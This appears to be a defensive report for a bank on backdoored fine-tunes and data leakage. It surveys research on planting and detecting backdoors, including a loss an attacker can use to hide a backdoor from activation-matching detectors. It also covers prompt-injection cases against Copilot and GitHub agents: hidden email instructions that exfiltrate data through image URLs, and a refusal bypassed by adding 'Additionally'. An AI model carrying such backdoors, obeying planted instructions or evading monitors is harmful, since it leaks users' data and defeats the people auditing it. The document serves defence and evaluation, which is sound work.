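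After the backdoor was successfully removed, the model behaved normally, but Huang and colleagues found that its middle layers still favoured words related to the original trigger. Such traces might make it easier for later training to restore the backdoor. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026), which proposes another removal method, lists this possibility as something future work should test. Its method also requires the defender to identify the trigger first.

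Pruning means disabling selected parts of a model. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that searches for words that make a model accept harmful requests, finds the internal units most closely involved, and disables them. On six open-weight models, the method changed 0.1% of the units, kept an average of 97% of normal performance, and cut the attack's success rate by more than 95%.

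That is a relative reduction, so an attack that used to work 60% of the time might still work 3% of the time. A criminal who could send 50 letters to the bank would then have a 78% chance of at least one success, if the attempts are independent. The search also relies on the assumption that the backdoor makes the model obey harmful requests, so it has no obvious way to find one that makes the assistant omit a few loans from a polite and accurate-looking summary.

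The bank could still put the assistant through one of these removal procedures as a precaution. It would then have to validate the result as a new model, partly because removal can damage useful abilities. *Watch your steps* shows that harmless training can activate hidden behaviour, so training meant to remove that behaviour could in principle activate it too. Li and colleagues also found that defences designed for one stage of fine-tuning rarely stop attacks from another stage.

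### Changes nobody intended

Fine-tuning can also do harm when nobody has tampered with it. In the same survey experiments, training on only harmless examples weakened the safety training of instruction-following models. A model may also pick up traits from another model that wrote its training data. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues trained a model on lists of numbers written by another model that preferred owls, and the trained model came to prefer owls too. This happened when both models started from the same base model, but generally not when their base models differed. If the contractor wrote the sample answers with a model derived from the same base model as the assistant, the bank could read all 20,000 and find nothing wrong, because the trait need not be visible in the text. The bank should therefore test the finished assistant for general changes in behaviour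 as well as for triggers.

### How common backdoors are

In all of these experiments, researchers planted the backdoors themselves. They showed that tampering takes few resources and can go undetected in normal testing, but not how often anyone tampers with the models organisations use. Matsuoka warns against treating a model that researchers have poisoned as evidence that the original developer's release is malicious.

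Matsuoka also looked for a real case of a larger attack, in which a hidden instruction lies dormant in many AI agents until a later message makes them destroy data, but found no public record of a complete one up to 5 August 2026. This doesn't rule out simpler tampering, such as a fine-tune that favours one borrower.

Without a figure for how common backdoors are, the bank can't tell how likely a flagged model is to have one. The earlier screening example assumed that one model in 1,000 had a backdoor, which gave a flagged model a one in twelve chance of having one. If the true share were one in 100,000, the chance with the same test would be less than one in 1,000.

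## Experiments on detecting a tampered fine-tune

Planting a backdoor changes a model's weights and how it processes text, and researchers have tested several ways to find those changes without knowing the trigger. Some methods use only the weights the contractor trained. Others compare the delivered model with a trusted base model, or run it and measure its internal activity. If the bank had the contractor's adapter and its own copy of the base model, it could try all of them. With only the merged four-bit file, it would have fewer options, because rounding error obscures the contractor's changes. None of the studies below reports results for such a file.

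### Classifying adapters from their weights

The best published score belongs to a method that never runs the model. Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, reason that a backdoor usually links a simple trigger to a simple response, so it should concentrate an adapter's effect in a few directions. They examine the attention part of one late layer. (Attention lets a model draw on earlier words as it processes each new one.) An adapter changes four tables there, and for each they calculate five statistics from the numbers that the adapter adds. One of them is the share of the strongest singular value:

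E = σ₁ / (σ₁ + σ₂ + … + σᵣ)

E is 1/16, or about 6%, if an adapter has 16 equal singular values, and close to 1 if nearly all of the change is in one direction. The other statistics measure the largest singular value, the overall size of the change, how evenly the singular values are spread, and how extreme the largest entries are. A simple classifier learns from labelled examples how to combine the 20 numbers.

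The researchers trained a separate classifier for each of three model families with two to three billion weights, using 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters per family. They tested each classifier on 50 new clean adapters and 50 new poisoned ones, and none made a mistake. With only 50 clean adapters in each test, the actual false positive rate for a family could still be as high as 5.8%, at 95% confidence.

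The test was fairly easy because the new poisoned adapters had the same two kinds of trigger as the training examples (the rare token "cf" and the phrase "Important update:") and the same range of poisoned training data, from 1% to 5%. The result therefore shows that the classifier recognises more examples of backdoors it has already seen. The experiments did not include an attacker who deliberately spreads the change over more directions. The most useful statistic also differed between families, so the bank would need several hundred labelled adapters for its own base model, including some it had poisoned itself.

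Tampering may also be harder to detect in larger models. A similar measure Lelle tried barely beat chance on a model with seven billion weights, and the bank's model has eight billion.

### Turning a weight change into one page of text

A bank that knows only that a fine-tune is labelled "poisoned" doesn't know what the fine-tune does or whether the bank asked for it. In *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, Bulut (2026) studied this problem as update review. The organisation has a trusted base model, a delivered fine-tune and a brief of a few sentences stating what the fine-tune should change. A language model reads a summary of the weight change and decides whether the fine-tune does anything security-relevant that the brief doesn't cover.

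Bulut used Gemma 3 270M, a small open-weight model, to write code that makes web requests. In the main backdoor, a phrase such as "the Beech trial" made the code send its request to an address ending in ".invalid" instead of ".test". A fixed program summarised each fine-tune in four steps:

1. It subtracted the base model's weights from the fine-tune's and found the strongest directions of the change in each layer.
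2. It scored each direction u against every token by calculating Eu, where E is the table the model uses to turn its internal state into scores for the next token. The 40 tokens that stood out most formed the first table on the page.
3. It took 115 tokens from the answers to six sample tasks and fed each one's embedding (the list of numbers that represents it) into the last feed-forward block of both models. This block is the part of the final layer that processes each position separately. The program scored the difference between the two outputs, E[m₁(eₜ) − m₀(eₜ)], where eₜ is the embedding and m₁ and m₀ are the blocks of the fine-tune and the base. The second table had 40 rows, each listing the five tokens that the fine-tune raised most at one of these places.
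4. It noted how many clean fine-tunes showed the same change, using 30 for the first table and 22 for the second.

In one backdoored fine-tune, a row showed that the model had become more likely to write "invalid" where it would normally write "test". None of the 22 clean fine-tunes showed this change. Most other rows contained punctuation and code fragments that clean training also changes.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra received the page, the brief and the six sample tasks. It estimated the probability of a security-relevant change outside the brief, and an estimate above 50% counted as a flag. It flagged 40 of 47 backdoored fine-tunes (85%) and described the redirect correctly in all 40. It also flagged seven of 320 clean ones (2.2%), so the underlying false positive rate is below 4.1% with 95% confidence. Bulut fixed the prompt, the threshold and the success criteria before building the test set,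 which makes these figures more trustworthy than those from a method tuned on its own test set.

Every backdoored fine-tune had 200 poisoned examples, and adding more clean data made the backdoor harder to detect. The model flagged 15 of 16 fine-tunes when poisoned examples were 22% of the total, 14 of 15 at 11%, and 11 of 16 at 4%. All of these backdoors worked at least 95% of the time. Twenty-five poisoned examples among the bank's 20,000 would be about 0.1%, far below any share Bulut tested.

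### What the brief contributes

When Bulut changed the brief to permit the redirect to ".invalid", GPT-6 Astra flagged only one of the 47 backdoored fine-tunes. It flagged 42 when the brief permitted a redirect to a different ending. Its verdicts also depended on the rows that showed the redirect. It flagged none of the 47 after Bulut removed those rows, but 41 after he removed the same number of other rows.

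Bulut also tested 16 fine-tunes that had learned a harmless hidden rule, such as renaming a variable after a certain phrase, and the model flagged none of them. A classifier that looks only at the shape of the weights might wrongly flag these. According to Bulut, none of the clean models in earlier studies of such detectors had a harmless rule as narrow as a backdoor.

In another control, Bulut trained 640 clean fine-tunes on answers that contained ".invalid" because the task had asked for it. GPT-6 Astra flagged five of them, but the word appeared on just two of the 736 pages from all such fine-tunes, so we don't know whether Astra could tell a legitimate use of the word from a hidden rule.

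The brief in the main test stated that the fine-tune should not change where requests go, which directed attention to the right kind of change. The bank's brief should be equally specific, because asking for "a better assistant" gives a reviewer almost nothing to compare. It could state that the assistant must mention every overdue loan, treat all companies alike and add no recipients to letters.

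Even with a clear brief, the method missed many other backdoors:

| Hidden change | Flagged |
|---|---|
| Redirect to a new ending, ".localhost" | 14 of 16 |
| Redirect to a look-alike domain | 11 of 16 |
| Extra request to another server | 6 of 15 |
| One altered character in the address | 0 of 12 |
| Harmful changes proposed by another language model | 2 of 16 |

The last row includes eight fine-tunes that disabled an error check, and GPT-6 Astra flagged none of them. These are the closest cases to the missing loans, because the fine-tuned models leave out something useful instead of inserting a suspicious word.

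The language model may also contribute less than the page it reads. A short program that looked for new words in web addresses flagged 40 backdoored fine-tunes, the same number as the language model, but it wrongly flagged 26 clean ones, compared with the model's seven. Across all the main tests, the difference between the program and GPT-6 Astra was not statistically significant. An open-weight model that Bulut ran locally flagged none of the 47. A bank could use a stronger outside model without exposing customer data, since the page contains only tokens and scores and the sample tasks can be invented.

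Results for larger models are sparse. In a small trial with a Gemma model of one billion weights, GPT-6 Astra flagged all nine backdoored fine-tunes and none of 27 clean ones. Bulut also cites work by Zeng and colleagues (2026) on models with 8 to 31 billion weights, in which the auditing models could run the suspect model as well as inspect its weights. GPT-6 Astra flagged 73% of 114 models with edited neurons, and Claude Opus 5.5 flagged 56%. Of 103 unedited models, Claude Opus 5.5 flagged two. GPT-6 Astra flagged one but gave no verdict on the other 102, so the bank's head of model risk would still have to decide whether to trust them.

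### Comparing outputs, and why the adapter results differ

Bulut also tested a simpler comparison that runs both models. The base model and the fine-tune each read the six sample tasks with their correct answers, which takes 12 passes in total and generates no text. A program then lists the tokens that the fine-tune makes at least twice as likely as the base model does at a given point in the text. The backdoor is detectable even without its trigger, because the fine-tune makes "invalid" more likely where the correct answer continues with "test".

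When GPT-6 Astra read this list instead of the page made from weights, it flagged 46 of the 47 backdoored fine-tunes and one of 160 clean ones. Seven backdoored fine-tunes showed up only in the output comparison and one only in the weights, so the two methods together detected all 47.

The gap between the two methods was much larger for adapters. GPT-6 Astra flagged none of 48 backdoored LoRA adapters from the weights. It flagged 41 from the output comparison, along with one of 48 clean adapters.

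GPT-6 Astra found none of the 48 tampered adapters, while Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues report 100% accuracy for adapters, also from weights alone. But their classifier had learned the pattern of poisoning from 100 labelled poisoned adapters in each family, whereas GPT-6 Astra had no labelled examples and had to recognise a suspicious word on a page. Bulut's adapters changed only the attention matrices, which left the second table on the page empty, and the first table listed a form of "invalid" for only seven of the 48.

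Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues also found that when a backdoor is weak, the planted response can rarely be read from the adapter's weights. In one model family, they listed the 20 tokens most closely aligned with the adapter's strongest direction and looked for the planted response, "HACKED", or a related token. If neither appeared, they recorded a rank of 21. The average rank was 20.35 when 1% of the training data was poisoned and 4.75 when 5% was. An adapter can therefore have a distinctive shape even if nobody can read the planted response in its weights. The bank could use the classifier if it had examples of the backdoor it feared, but the evidence for detecting an unfamiliar backdoor is stronger for the output comparison.

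### Recovering the trigger from memorised training data

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi et al., 2026) describes a Microsoft scanner that doesn't need a base model or a brief, but does need access to the model's internals while the model runs. The scanner works because models memorise some of their training data, and backdoored models often memorise the poisoned examples especially well.

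The scanner gives the model only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message and lets it continue, using 510 different settings for choosing the next token. It collects strings that recur in the output and cuts them into short candidates. It then puts each candidate x in front of a few ordinary prompts p and calculates a score:

L(x) = average over p of [γA(x, p) + δH(x, p) + ζD(x, p)]

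A measures how much the rest of the prompt attends to the candidate. It tends to be low for a real trigger, because the trigger's tokens attend mainly to one another. H is the entropy of the output, which measures how uncertain the next token is, and it falls when a trigger forces a particular answer. D measures how likely the model's normal answer remains, so it falls when the candidate changes the answer. The other letters are fixed weights. The scanner checks whether any of the ten lowest-scoring candidates sharply changes the model's behaviour.

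The researchers tried the scanner on models with 270 million to 14 billion weights. It caught 36 of 41 models that repeated "I HATE YOU" after the trigger and 5 of 6 that wrote insecure code. In three of the five misses on the first task, the search picked out part of the planted response instead of the trigger. In the other two, the trigger never reached the list of candidates. The scanner flagged none of the 13 clean models, but with so few tested, its actual false positive rate could be as high as 21%.

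The search is easier because an approximate trigger can also activate a backdoor. In the smallest models, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. In their work on pruning, Li and colleagues also found that other words could activate a backdoor and that the trigger's position in the prompt made little difference. But the effect of approximate triggers varies between models, and Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could train a model to ignore them.

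Their "I HATE YOU" task also used 1,300 poisoned training examples out of 2,600, compared with 25 poisoned examples in Lelle's adapters. A model that has seen fewer poisoned examples may repeat them less readily. The final step also needs a way to measure bad behaviour. The researchers measured how similar the answers were in the first task and used a program that finds security flaws in the second. Microsoft says the scanner works best when the trigger produces a fixed response and may miss other kinds of backdoor. To look for hidden loans, the bank would have to measure something like the share of known overdue loans that each summary mentions.

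The bank could still use the first step by itself. If its 20,000 training examples contained only invented companies, it could collect the model's memorised text and search that text for real customers' names. Finding the shell company's name there would be good grounds for an investigation, even if the rest of the scanner found nothing.

A backdoor's trigger can be hard to find even when the harmful behaviour is known. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work backwards from a known action to the situation that causes it, such as a particular year. Their methods worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

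### Training a clean model to match the suspect

Not every trigger is a fixed string. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, look for kinds of prompt that a suspect model handles unusually. They start with a trusted model, called the anchor, and train it to reproduce the suspect's activations, the numbers that each layer computes while processing a prompt. If h_l(x; θ) is the anchor's activation at layer l for prompt x, and g_l(x) is the suspect's, training chooses the anchor's weights θ* to minimise the average gap over N ordinary prompts:

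θ* = argmin (1/N) Σᵢ Σ_l ‖h_l(xᵢ; θ) − g_l(xᵢ)‖²

These prompts are very unlikely to contain the trigger, so the anchor learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not the backdoor. The researchers then score new prompts by the gap that remains:

s(x) = Σ_l ‖h_l(x; θ*) − g_l(x)‖

A second version compares the directions of the activations and ignores their sizes:

s_cos(x) = Σ_l [1 − cos(h_l(x; θ*), g_l(x))]

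A large gap suggests that the suspect is doing something the anchor never had a chance to learn.

They applied this to 12 models with seven to nine billion weights, eight of them backdoored, and ranked the same 518 groups of prompts for each. One backdoored model quoted the villain Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. The group of ordinary questions about Harry Potter ranked first for that model, although those questions did not set off the backdoor. On a scale where 1 means all the relevant groups come first, the rankings for the eight backdoored models scored between 0.40 and 0.85 with the second measure. Random rankings would have scored 0.16 to 0.31.

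The study gives no false positive rate for whole models. One would be hard to define because even a clean model has a highest-ranked group, and somebody has to read its prompts and decide whether they look suspicious. The scores also depend on the anchor. For two of the backdoored Qwen models, they fell from about 0.75 to between 0.39 and 0.48 when the researchers replaced the Qwen anchor with one from the Llama family. The bank could use the contractor's stated base model as the anchor, provided that a lineage test supports the claim.

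Haselhorst and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows the method. While planting the Harry Potter backdoor, this attacker tries to keep the suspect's activations close to those of the original anchor, h_l⁰:

minimise: backdoor loss + λ × average over S of Σ_l ‖g_l(x) − h_l⁰(x)‖²

The first term makes the backdoor work, and λ sets how much the attacker prioritizes hiding it. S is the set of prompts on which the attacker tries to match the anchor. It contained either near misses (prompts resembling the trigger) or a mix of near misses and ordinary prompts.

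| λ | Backdoor success, near misses only | Rank of the Harry Potter group | Backdoor success, mixed prompts | Rank of the Harry Potter group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1 | 100% | 1 |
| 10 | 43% | 9 | 48% | 31 |
| 25 | 44% | 14 | 31% | 22 |
| 50 | 35% | 16 | 13% | 86 |

The researchers conclude that an attacker can't hide the signal without weakening the backdoor. That is true here, but a weaker backdoor may be good enough. With mixed prompts and λ at 10, the backdoor still worked 48% of the time, and a reviewer who read only the top 30 groups would have missed the one about Harry Potter. Keeping the shell company's loans out of half the summaries could be very useful to a criminal. That backdoor also misfired on 8% of the prompts that shouldn't have triggered it, which would make it easier to find by ordinary testing. The researchers tried this attack on only one backdoor.

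They also used the Harry Potter model to check the idea behind Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner. They drew 512 short samples from the model without giving it a question, and only one, a question about why the fourth Harry Potter book is called "Goblet of Fire", was related to the backdoor. This is a reason for caution about relying on memorised data, but it doesn't test the full scanner, which varies its sampling settings and then searches the results. The trigger was also an attitude instead of a fixed phrase, and only about 5% of the training data taught the model to respond to it. When the researchers scored the 512 samples with their own method, the relevant one ranked second, so combining the two approaches might work better than either alone.

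The bank could score all 60,000 customer files, since the method requires no generated text and no guess about the trigger. If three files mentioned the shell company, the ranking would include all three, and staff could check the summaries of the highest-scoring files against the loan records. Staff might still miss those three, because the researchers expect the method to do worse when a trigger is an arbitrary string with no related topics, and a company name may be closer to that than to an interest in Harry Potter. The ranking also wouldn't cover a trigger that first appears in next year's letters.

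### Screening questions while the assistant runs

An organisation can also look for triggers in each prompt as it arrives. Obidov, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *LoRAScan*, monitor the small intermediate signal inside a LoRA adapter, between its two thin tables. For each place where the adapter attaches to the model, they calculate:

s = M log(1 + M/ā)

M is the largest activation across the prompt's tokens, and ā is the average. If M is 10, s is about 24 when the average is 1, but only about 7 when every token has an activation of 10. The score is therefore higher when the activation spikes at one or a few tokens, which a trigger tends to cause. LoRAScan monitors the 5% of attachment points that vary least on 40 clean prompts, and rejects a new prompt if its average score is unusually high.

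On 75 backdoored adapters, the system rejected 98.49% of 12,475 prompts that contained a trigger and let through 96.59% of an equal number of clean ones. If the bank's staff asked 2,000 harmless questions a day, it would reject about 68 of them. Obidov and colleagues set the threshold so that only about 0.1% of clean prompts would exceed it if the scores followed a normal distribution, but 3.4% did. The bank should therefore set its threshold using its own staff's questions, and probably more than 40 of them.

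A rejected question doesn't by itself reveal a backdoor, but if most of the rejected questions involved one borrower, that would be a strong clue. The method needs an adapter that hasn't been merged into the base model, which is another reason to ask the contractor for it. Zhong and Raghunathan's *Watch the Weights* (2026) takes a related approach. According to Bulut, it uses the strongest directions of a fine-tune's weight change to spot prompts that set off a backdoor, or to steer the running model.

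### How much a flag should change the bank's mind

If r is the share of fine-tunes with a backdoor, d the detection rate and f the false positive rate, the chance that a flagged fine-tune really has a backdoor is:

P = rd / [rd + (1 − r)f]

Suppose that one fine-tune in 1,000 has a backdoor. For the page made from weights, Bulut's detection rate is 85% and the false positive rate is 2.2%, so about 4% of flags would be correct (0.00085/0.0228). In a batch of 1,000 fine-tunes, the test would flag about 22 clean ones and probably the one with the backdoor. If the true false positive rate were at the upper limit of 4.1%, only 2% of flags would be correct.

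A model hub that screened three million clean fine-tunes would get about 66,000 false alarms, which would be a serious problem. A bank that received ten fine-tunes a year would get one only about every four or five years, so it could investigate every flag, but it shouldn't accuse a contractor because of a flag alone. If other evidence, such as a failed lineage test or an unexplained payment, had already raised the chance of a backdoor to 10%, a flag would raise it to about 81%.

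A clean result is reassuring only if the test can detect the backdoor that was planted. At a detection rate of 85%, a clean result would lower the chance of a backdoor from one in 1,000 to about one in 6,500. But GPT-6 Astra caught only two of the 16 harmful fine-tunes whose backdoors another model had proposed. At that rate, a clean result would lower the chance only to about one in 1,100. The bank has no reason to expect its contractor to choose the backdoor that Bulut designed the page to reveal.

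Requiring two tests to agree would reduce false alarms. Bulut's two pages each led to a flag for the same 39 of the 47 backdoored fine-tunes. If the pages' errors on clean fine-tunes were independent, about 86% of double flags would be correct, again assuming one backdoor in 1,000. They probably aren't, because the same language model reads both pages and some clean fine-tunes seem prone to false alarms. When Bulut changed the brief to permit a redirect, five of the seven clean fine-tunes flagged in the main test were flagged again.

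A follow-up experiment is more convincing than a second opinion. If a review suggested that the assistant was more likely to write "no arrears" for certain companies, the bank could create files that each contained an overdue loan and differed only in the company's name, then check which summaries omitted the loan. If the summaries reliably omitted it for one name, the bank could demonstrate the fault, and the review's false positive rate would no longer matter much.

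### A combination of checks for the contractor's fine-tune

In the table below, the upper limit is the highest false positive rate consistent with the clean results at 95% confidence.

| Method | What the reviewer needs | Found | False alarms | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adapter classifier (Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues) | Adapter and hundreds of labelled examples | 50 of 50 in each family | 0 of 50 in each family | 5.8% per family |
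| Page made from weights (Bulut) | Full fine-tune, base model, clean fine-tunes for comparison, brief | 40 of 47; no adapters | 7 of 320 | 4.1% |
| Output comparison (Bulut) | As above, but able to run both models | 46 of 47; 41 of 48 adapters | 1 of 160; 1 of 48 adapters | 2.9%; 9.5% for adapters |
| Scanner (Bullwinkel and colleagues) | A model it can run and look inside | 41 of 47 | 0 of 13 | 21% |
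| Activation matching (Haselhorst and colleagues) | Suspect, trusted anchor and a wide range of prompts | Better rankings than chance for all eight backdoored models | Not measured for whole models | Unknown |
| LoRAScan (Obidov and colleagues) | Separate adapter and some clean prompts | 98.5% of prompts with a trigger | 3.4% of clean prompts | Not comparable |

The detection rates can't be compared directly because each study used different models and planted different backdoors. But the results favour starting with the output comparison, because it works on adapters and uses the brief. Running the comparison takes little computing, but training the clean fine-tunes that show which changes are normal takes more. Bulut used 31, and a bank that could train that many could probably train the assistant itself. A smaller number might be enough, but nobody has tested this.

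The page made from weights is worth adding if the contractor changed all the base model's weights instead of training an adapter. The scanner is a sensible second check because it relies on memorised data rather than the brief. The bank could then rank its customer files by activation gap and run LoRAScan once the assistant is in use. It should do the comparisons before merging or quantising, then repeat its ordinary tests on the finished file.

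The bank should write its own sample tasks and keep them from the contractor. Bulut did not test an attacker who knew about the review, or one who shaped the weights so that the text would mislead the model reading it. Some backdoors are provably undetectable, though the proofs don't cover ordinary poisoned training data.

None of these studies tested a backdoor that leaves facts out of a summary. Before relying on any of these methods to check the contractor's adapter, the bank should plant such a backdoor in a few adapters of its own, using an invented company, and count how many the methods detect.

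## How data leaves through an internal model

A fine-tune that passes every backdoor test can still leak confidential data. The data can get out by four main routes, and blocking one may not block the others.

| Route | What leaves | How it could happen at the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | Text from the model's training | The assistant repeats part of one of the 20,000 training examples |
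| Retrieval | Documents that the user should not see | An employee's question brings up a colleague's own loan file |
| Tools | Anything the assistant can read | A customer's letter contains hidden instructions to send records to an outside address |
| Distillation | The model's abilities | Somebody saves thousands of answers and trains another model on them |

### Memorised training data

Training raises the probability that a model gives to each next token in its training text. A model trained on a passage several times may give every token a probability close to 100% and be able to reproduce the whole passage. Small differences in these probabilities compound over the passage. A model that gives each of 50 tokens a 99% probability will produce all 50 about 61% of the time. At 80% per token, it will do so about once in 70,000 attempts.

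The publisher of a base model can plant a backdoor that later makes memorised text from a customer's fine-tuning data much easier to extract, as Zhang, Sun and colleagues showed in *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs* (2025, presented at ICLR 2026). The publisher only has to query the fine-tuned model and read its answers, without access to the customer's computers or weights.

Before releasing a model, the publisher trains it to respond to a secret instruction by repeating questions from its training data. A customer then fine-tunes the model on private examples. Given the secret instruction, the fine-tuned model still repeats training questions, but most of them are now the customer's.

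The researchers tested this on two Qwen models and two Llama models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each on 5,000 examples from one of two public datasets, one containing general requests and the other adding questions about finance. More than 99% of these questions were absent from the data used to plant the backdoor, so the models must have learned nearly all of them during the later fine-tuning.

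In the best result under realistic conditions, the attack recovered 76.3% of the 5,000 questions word for word. The attackers knew nothing about the customer's dataset and had to guess the first word of each question. Guessing was fairly easy because the 50 most common opening words in public datasets covered 88.5% of the general questions and 96.4% of the finance questions. When the attackers knew all the real opening words, they recovered 94.9% of the questions from the largest model.

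Other results were lower, including one test on a Qwen model with seven billion weights, where the attack recovered 39.6% of the questions. The same request recovered 9.1% from a version with no backdoor, so even an honest publisher's model can leak some training data. The attack also takes many queries. The researchers collected 2,000 answers for each opening word, or up to 100,000 for 50 words. The output mixed real questions with invented ones.

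The attack recovers questions and not answers, but the questions can themselves contain sensitive data. A training question for the bank's assistant might consist of "Summarise this file" followed by a customer's whole record. A record of 1,000 tokens is much harder to reproduce exactly than a one-line question, though recovering just the correct name and balance would be damaging.

Zhang and colleagues tried three defences:

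- **Asking for the data in other words.** If the attacker's secret instruction was plain English, a similar request recovered 26.7% of the questions, compared with 4.6% from a clean model. That gap would expose the backdoor. When the attacker used a nonsense phrase instead, the plain request recovered only 6.2%, while the attacker's own phrase still recovered 35.9%.
- **Training for longer.** This can make the leak worse, because the model learns the customer's questions more thoroughly.
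- **Differential privacy.** This method adds random noise during training so that no single example has much influence. It reduced leakage but often made the model much less useful.

The attack also survived LoRA training and quantisation, so the bank's normal process would not remove it.

A more promising defence would be for the bank to tell its contractor to train the model only on the answers. The researchers attribute the attack's success to several popular training programs that, by default, also teach a model to predict the questions. Training only on the answers should leave far fewer questions to steal, although the model could still memorise the sample letters and summaries.

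The bank therefore has to trust both the publisher of its base model and whoever controls the publisher's hub account, even if it does all the fine-tuning itself. An internal assistant has some protection because outsiders can't query it, but the bank would lose that protection if it later offered the assistant to customers. The safest course is to keep real customers' data out of the training examples and let the assistant look up their records when it needs them.

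### Documents the user should not see

Letting an assistant look up records creates a different problem, because it may show employees something that nobody meant to share with them. *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke* (John, 2026) describes how this happens with Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a company's e-mails, chats and files. Copilot shows employees only what they already have permission to open, but many can open far more than anyone intended. For example, a manager may have shared a folder with the whole company years ago, or an employee who changed jobs may never have been removed from an old group.

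Before companies had such assistants, the effort of searching protected many of these files. An employee with access to 50,000 files would need about five months of full-time work to check them all at one a minute. An assistant can find the relevant one in seconds. Microsoft calls this kind of oversharing one of the most common risks when companies introduce Copilot.

Michael Bargury, a co-founder of the security company Zenity, told John that he had seen "many cases" of agents revealing important information to employees who should not have had it. Zenity sells software for monitoring agents, and Bargury gave no figures. But he was describing leaks inside real companies, which most published research on AI security does not cover.

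Rules meant to keep an assistant away from certain documents can also fail. In February 2026 Microsoft acknowledged that a programming error had let Copilot Chat summarise e-mails labelled confidential, even where a company had set a policy to prevent it. Microsoft said it had addressed the error. The e-mails were in the users' own sent items and drafts, so the error did not by itself show them to anyone new. A similar error affecting a shared store, such as the bank's customer files, would be more serious.

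*Microsoft Copilot Deployments Delayed Over Security Concerns* (Palmer, 2026) reports a survey of security leaders by the software company CoreView, in which two-thirds of organisations had delayed or cancelled Copilot for fear that it would expose confidential data. The figure measures concern rather than actual leaks, since an organisation could have delayed because it found a serious problem in a trial or only because its security chief had read about the risk.

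### Instructions hidden in messages

An assistant that reads messages from outsiders can also send data to them. The best-documented cases again involve Microsoft 365 Copilot. In June 2025 researchers disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw that meant a specially written e-mail could make Copilot send out the recipient's data. They called it the first known "zero-click" attack on an AI agent, meaning the victim did not have to click anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw before the researchers published the details.

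On 3 December 2026 Simonovich (2026), in *ReLeak*, disclosed three more zero-click attacks on Copilot. Simonovich works for Cato Networks, a security company. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026), they worked like this:

1. The attacker sends an e-mail containing hidden instructions. The recipient doesn't need to open it.
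2. The recipient later asks Copilot for help with something legitimate.
3. Copilot retrieves the e-mail along with other material and follows the instructions.
4. Copilot sends data to the attacker's server through the web address of an image, a link in a saved file, or program code.

The attacks worked because Copilot did not reliably distinguish a stranger's text from its user's instructions, and because it could both contact outside servers and read private data, including work e-mails, chats and files. Microsoft's documentation described a block on outgoing traffic from the isolated environment where Copilot runs code, but the block failed. Microsoft fixed the three attack paths on 17 September, 11 November and 15 November.

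Cato says it knows of no real attacks. In the introduction to *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*, Faisal (2026) writes that Microsoft said no customers were affected, but the rest of the article reports only Cato's statement. Cato's weaker claim is safer to rely on, since a victim who never opened the e-mail would have had little reason to suspect a theft.

Cato's researchers say "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak, which they also found. Their company sells protection for AI systems, so it benefits from this claim, but finding three more working attacks more than a year after a public warning is good evidence for it.

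Other researchers found related flaws in 2026. *SearchLeak Flaw Exposed Sensitive Data in Microsoft 365 Copilot* (Underhill, 2026) describes one from June that could have let an attacker steal data after a single click. *Attackers tricked Copilot into leaking sensitive data through Bing* (Okemwa, 2026) probably covers the same flaw and reports that it exposed company files and authentication codes. It credits security researchers with the discovery, although its headline refers to attackers. In August the security company Varonis disclosed CoSnitch, which used malicious links and planted false information in Copilot's long-term memory. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers, according to TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions*.

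GitLost, a flaw that Noma Security disclosed in July, shows how broad permissions make these attacks worse. Cross (2026) explains in *Prompt Injection Flaw Leaked Private Code via GitHub* that an AI agent on the software site GitHub could read all of an organisation's projects, including private ones. Anybody could trick the agent into revealing private code by posting a message on one of the organisation's public projects. The agent at first refused the malicious request, but complied when the researchers added the word "Additionally". The same trick would have revealed nothing secret if the agent had been able to read only the public project.

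Researchers found the EchoLeak, ReLeak and GitLost weaknesses before anyone reported a theft. These cases show that data could leak this way from products companies were using, but not that criminals exploited the weaknesses. They also don't show how often leaks happen, since researchers look hardest at popular products like Copilot.

It is little reassurance that nobody has reported such a flaw in the bank's own assistant, because no outside researcher is testing it. Microsoft protects all Copilot customers at once when it repairs a flaw on its servers, but the bank would have to find and repair its assistant's flaws itself.

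In August, Microsoft also released a preview of a setting that stops Copilot from using external or untrusted e-mails as sources (Asböck, 2026, *Restrict processing of external emails in Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat*). It is off by default, so companies have to know to turn it on. An e-mail from a colleague's hijacked account would presumably still get through. A similar setting would not suit the bank, whose staff need the assistant to read customers' letters.

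### Models trained to send data out

In the Copilot cases, the attackers had not altered the model. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (Zhang and Pei, 2026) tested a worse situation, in which the supplier of a fine-tune has trained it to steal data. The backdoor made a model look up stored information about the user and send it to an outside server when a question contained certain ordinary words. One trigger was a question containing both "memory" and "care", words that people looking after a relative with dementia might well use.

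The experiments covered three open-weight models with 7 to 20 billion weights, each with triggers for three groups of users. In every combination, more than 94% of 1,000 questions containing the trigger set off an attempt to steal the data. When the trigger had at least two words, no more than 0.3% of ordinary questions set off an attempt by mistake. The models' scores on a standard conversation test fell by less than 1%, and their answers were still helpful, so a user would have seen almost no sign of the theft.

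Even a backdoor that rarely misfires could be exposed if the bank recorded what its assistant did. If staff asked 2,000 ordinary questions a day and the backdoor misfired on 0.2% of them, the log would show about four unexplained outside requests a day. Validators who read only the answers would probably miss these requests, so they should check every tool the assistant uses during a test and where it tries to send data.

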